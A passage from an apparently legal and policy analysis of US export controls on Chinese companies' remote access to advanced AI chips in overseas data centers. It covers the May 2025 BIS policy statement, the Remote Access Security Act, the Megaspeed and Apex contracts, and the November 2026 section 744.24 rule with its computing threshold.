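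Direct criticism of the training statement as too weak is hard to find in 2025. The argument has to be inferred from the comments of people who wanted to close the cloud gap, some of whom spoke before the statement came out. In *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House Foreign Affairs Committee Unanimously* (2025), released by his office on 9 April, Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, complained that chips the government had blocked from export were "still accessible through cloud technologies". His bill, which the committee had approved by 51 votes to 0, would add remote access to the export control statute.

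The statement did not address that complaint because, on the narrow reading, it did not cover commercial training. A lab that works for the military also has a strong incentive to describe its project as commercial.

Support for the Remote Access Security Act continued after the statement. In December 2025, the Office of Sen. David McCormick (2025) announced a Senate version with Democrat Ron Wyden. The announcement gave the example of a Chinese company renting a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data center, and did not mention a military customer. Under the bill, Commerce could require a license if it found that such access put national security at risk. When the House passed Rep. Mike Lawler's bill in January 2026, he said that, as the rules stood, "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act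 Passes House*, 2026).

The best argument against calling the guidance weak is that BIS threatened to add foreign companies that had broken no rule to the Entity List. Crowell & Moring therefore compared the threat to a "secondary sanction", which penalizes outsiders for dealing with a target. But the threat deters providers only if they expect BIS to carry it out against companies that serve ordinary commercial labs.

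### What would settle the disagreement

The restatement and notice views differ on whether guidance can create a duty that the regulation does not state. A contested enforcement case would decide this if the supplier knew it was helping to train a model for a Chinese company, asked nothing more, and had no other sign of a military use. If BIS won, the red flag Morrison Foerster describes would have become a duty to investigate. If BIS only brought cases with separate evidence of a military purpose, Jenner's description would be more accurate. A settlement would be weaker evidence, since a company may pay to avoid a long fight with the agency that licenses its exports.

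Cloud companies' behavior is weaker evidence, but it suggests that the guidance changed little. In January 2026, eight months after the statement, Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) still described the companies' compliance operations as based on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export. It warned that the bill could significantly disrupt those operations.

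The charge that the guidance is weak depends more on whether a provider can know what a customer's model is for. Most proposed checks on cloud customers deal with identity. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* describes a January 2024 proposal under which American providers and their foreign resellers would verify foreign customers and report when foreigners train large models that could help in cyberattacks. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole* presents a bill that would make American cloud platforms verify who their users are. Such checks can show that a customer is Chinese, but not whether its model will end up with military intelligence. When a customer starts training a general-purpose model, it may not yet have decided who will use it.

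Providers' records from real rentals would show how much they can learn about their customers. Contracts, sales emails and requests for technical help might reveal a customer's purpose, and public tenders might show that the customer works for the Chinese armed forces. A control based on what providers know can work if such material usually reveals military projects. But if a typical file contains only a company name, an order for chips and a bill, the military condition will rarely be met, and restricting commercial training would require a rule based on the customer's nationality or the amount of computing.

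## Chinese use of rented American chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies kept contracting for American chips in overseas data centers after the policy statement, apparently on a very large scale. The most detailed figures are for Megaspeed, a Singapore supplier founded in 2023. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Reuters obtained records of 110 contracts that Megaspeed approved internally in 2024 and 2025. The contracts cover US$13.3 billion of Nvidia hardware subject to US export controls on China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) (the headline is in Singapore dollars).

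Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and another is a $2.12 billion refundable deposit for 615 systems. Both amended an agreement to supply computing power, under which a customer uses chips in an overseas data center without buying them. Each works out to about $3.45 million per system, which is far too much for an eight-chip server but close to the price of a full rack of 72 Blackwell chips. If the systems were such racks, the first order covered about 32,000 chips.

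These figures measure contracts, and Reuters could not tell from the records who used the computing power or whether Chinese companies used it remotely. The records also do not show hardware reaching China. The figures cover periods before and after May 2025, so they cannot show whether the policy statement slowed the business. They also do not distinguish training models from running them.

### Partial measures and the Kimi K3 review

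In January 2026, when BIS moved to case-by-case review for some chips bound for China, it attached conditions about remote access. The company receiving the chips must screen its customers to keep out unauthorized remote users, such as parties that part 744 of the EAR prohibits (Federal Register, 2026). License applicants must also name remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there (Federal Register, 2026). These conditions applied only to those licenses, so a Malaysian data center that had bought its chips without needing a license did not have to meet them.

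The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed the same month, would have given Commerce explicit power over remote access. In August 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that House-passed legislation granting that power still needed to clear the Senate. When BIS acted in November, it relied on the export control statute of 2018, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

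According to Crowell & Moring, the guidance of 31 May 2026 on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries rests on an end-user control in section 744.23. The guidance concerns companies that receive chips. A company such as Apex therefore needed a license to take delivery of advanced chips, but the guidance did not stop it from renting them.

According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS also let genuine data center operators that were already using advanced chips keep using and servicing them until further notice, provided they otherwise complied with the EAR. BIS pointed companies to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, which the firm took as a possible sign of tougher enforcement.

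In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the newest American systems on benchmarks. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. A few days later, BIS's enforcement arm began a review. Stanciuc, relying on Bloomberg's reporting, wrote that officials were drawing up one list of countries from which smugglers move chips into China and another of countries with chips that Chinese companies use remotely. The accusation does not establish how Moonshot trained the model or how much computing power it rented.

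The review bears on the dispute over how to read the policy statement. Under the broad reading, training a model for a Beijing lab on advanced chips in Thailand had required a license since at least May 2025. Yet almost fifteen months later, Stanciuc reported that remote access was not illegal and that it was unclear whether BIS could police cloud deals at all. This is a journalist's account of the law, not a ruling, but it fits the narrow reading much better. Commerce had also drafted and shelved its own rules, including one to limit sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

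### What section 744.24 requires

BIS announced its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", the term used in earlier rules, because an executive order changed the government's terminology. Its "advanced SI semiconductors" are AI chips.

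The new section 744.24 requires a license to export or reexport advanced chips, or to transfer them within a country, if the sender knows that a data center will use them to provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent does. The requirement applies wherever the data center is, and whether the companies' access is direct or indirect. It applies even if the sender does not know of any military use.

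BIS wrote the rule to control the chips themselves and did not declare that renting them out is an export. Wiley concluded in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows the agency's old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it. Writing the rule this way also let BIS act without waiting for Congress, because the 2018 statute already covers the movement of chips and changes in their use.

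Changes in use matter because a data center may find Chinese customers only after its chips arrive. If it then gives those customers more computing power than the threshold allows, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer needs a license. Morrison Foerster noted that the requirement applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. BIS has thus adopted the argument that a provider's end use can change while the provider keeps the servers, a point the policy statement had left uncertain.

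The EAR normally exempts foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American content. According to Morrison Foerster, that exemption does not apply here if anyone reexporting or transferring the product knows of a prohibited use. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the control by building American chips into a foreign-made server.

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS reasoned that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption may be difficult to enforce because a cluster that ranks videos can also train a language model. A provider relying on the exemption has to know what its customer is running, which the rest of section 744.24 mostly does not require.

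BIS will review applications case by case, so the section is not a ban. Data centers that were providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS may have chosen this threat because a data center that continues an old rental is not shipping or receiving anything, so it is hard to identify a new transfer to license.

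The BIS rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those for companies with American headquarters or parents that meet reporting requirements. It repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

### How many chips the threshold allows

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP. A chip's TPP is, roughly, the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so

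989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips.

The same calculation with Nvidia's published speeds gives the following limits for newer hardware.

| Hardware | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Number that reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 989 | 15,824 | About 758 |
| B200 (Blackwell) chip | 2,250 | 36,000 | About 333 |
| GB200 rack with 72 Blackwell chips | 180,000 | 2,880,000 | Just over 4 |

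In eight-chip servers, 758 H100s draw about one megawatt, a tenth of the threshold at which BIS advised extra scrutiny of a data center in its 2025 diversion guidance. If Apex's 440 systems were 72-chip racks, that order exceeded the threshold about a hundredfold.

TPP measures the speed of the rented hardware, not the total work it does. A Chinese lab could rent 700 H100s for a year, about 6.1 million chip-hours, and stay below the limit. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on a similar processor to train its V3 model in 2024. Section 744.24 therefore allows serious training, though a lab with so few chips would struggle to keep up with competitors that have tens of thousands.

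Because a customer might also try to spread its work over several sites, BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster described as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. If a provider runs a Chinese customer's work on 500 H100s in each of two linked data centers, the total is over the limit, but it may not be if the data centers aren't linked. The firm advised operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and suggested that companies comment to BIS on how the threshold works.

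### The rule and the policy statement compared

| | Policy statement of May 2025 | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding force | Guidance on existing catch-all controls | A regulation with its own license requirement |
| Knowledge of a military or weapons use | Necessary, on the narrow reading | Not necessary |
| Customers | Companies with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau | The same, plus companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there |
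| Activity | Training | Training and running models, except commercial recommender systems |
| Minimum size | None | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP |
| Who may need a license | Chip suppliers, providers that transfer chips, and US persons who help with training | Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the chips, including a data center's owner or operator when the use changes |
| BIS's review of applications | Presumption of denial for military intelligence | Case by case |

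The biggest practical change is that, under section 744.24, a seller mainly has to establish who owns the customer and how much computing power it will get. Under the policy statement, a careful seller had to judge what a Chinese customer's model was for. Customers can hide their ownership, but investigators can check it against company registers, contracts and payments. In the earlier hypothetical, the Beijing lab's 2,000 H100s come to about 31.6 million TPP, more than twice the threshold.

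The catch-all controls behind the policy statement still matter for smaller rentals. A provider might acquire 200 chips, far below the threshold, knowing that they will train a model for Chinese military intelligence. A supplier that also knows this still needs a license under section 744.22. Section 744.6 also remains the main control on the work of American engineers and bankers, because section 744.24 controls the movement and use of chips. However, an engineer who keeps servicing chips after learning that the provider lacks a required license could violate General Prohibition 10.

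### Whether earlier rentals were legal

BIS may not share Wiley's view that earlier controls left remote access unrestricted. Morrison Foerster reported that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects that Chinese companies used remotely. If the earlier controls did restrict remote access, a provider that broke them could face penalties for rentals it had thought lawful.

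Both sides can find support in BIS's explanation of the rule. BIS calls the restrictions "new", which suggests that they were not already in force. But it also calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls" and says that a license was already necessary to export or transfer advanced chips "for" companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. A provider that bought chips to fill one Chinese customer's order could be seen as acquiring them for that customer, even though the provider owned the servers.

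Wiley has the better argument about ordinary cloud services, given BIS's advisory opinions and its 2023 request for ideas on regulating such services. The 90-day period also supports Wiley, because BIS would have had little reason to let providers continue if it already considered every large rental to a Chinese company a violation. Wiley's statement is still a little too broad, since the military-intelligence and weapons controls applied throughout.

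Dedicated clusters are harder cases. A Chinese customer pays in advance for a set number of systems, and the provider then orders them. Such a deal can look like a purchase through an intermediary. Its legality may depend on details such as who chose the hardware, who controlled it and what happened to it when the contract ended.

### First reactions and the Entity List

Much of the early comment on the rule was about where it came from. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS attributed the writing and direction of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

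The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, and about her alleged role in smuggling chips to China. He returned to the job 11 days after resigning. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may explain why the government acted that week, but the August review and the shelved drafts show that officials had been working on the problem for months.

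Morrison Foerster told clients that some of the changes were unexpected and would have major implications for many industries. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to send BIS their comments. AsiaOne reported that China's government rejected the accusations surrounding Alice Huang as groundless, but the government was responding to the scandal, not the rule.

On 23 November, BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. BIS cited a significant risk that they would be involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorized users, according to Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) noted that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Alibaba disputed Apex's listing, saying it had never diverted chips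 in violation of US restrictions.

Like the threat in the policy statement, the November listing does not depend on a proven violation, but its stated ground is diversion, not training. The policy statement cannot have prompted the investigation of Megaspeed, which began in 2024, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). It is unclear whether BIS has cited the statement in any other listing or enforcement case.

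Companies responded quickly to direct pressure. ChinaTechNews reported that investigators asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed in May 2025 and that Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list the following month. After BIS's Entity Listing, the data center operator DayOne cut ties with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reported the split on 3 December, ten days after the listing.
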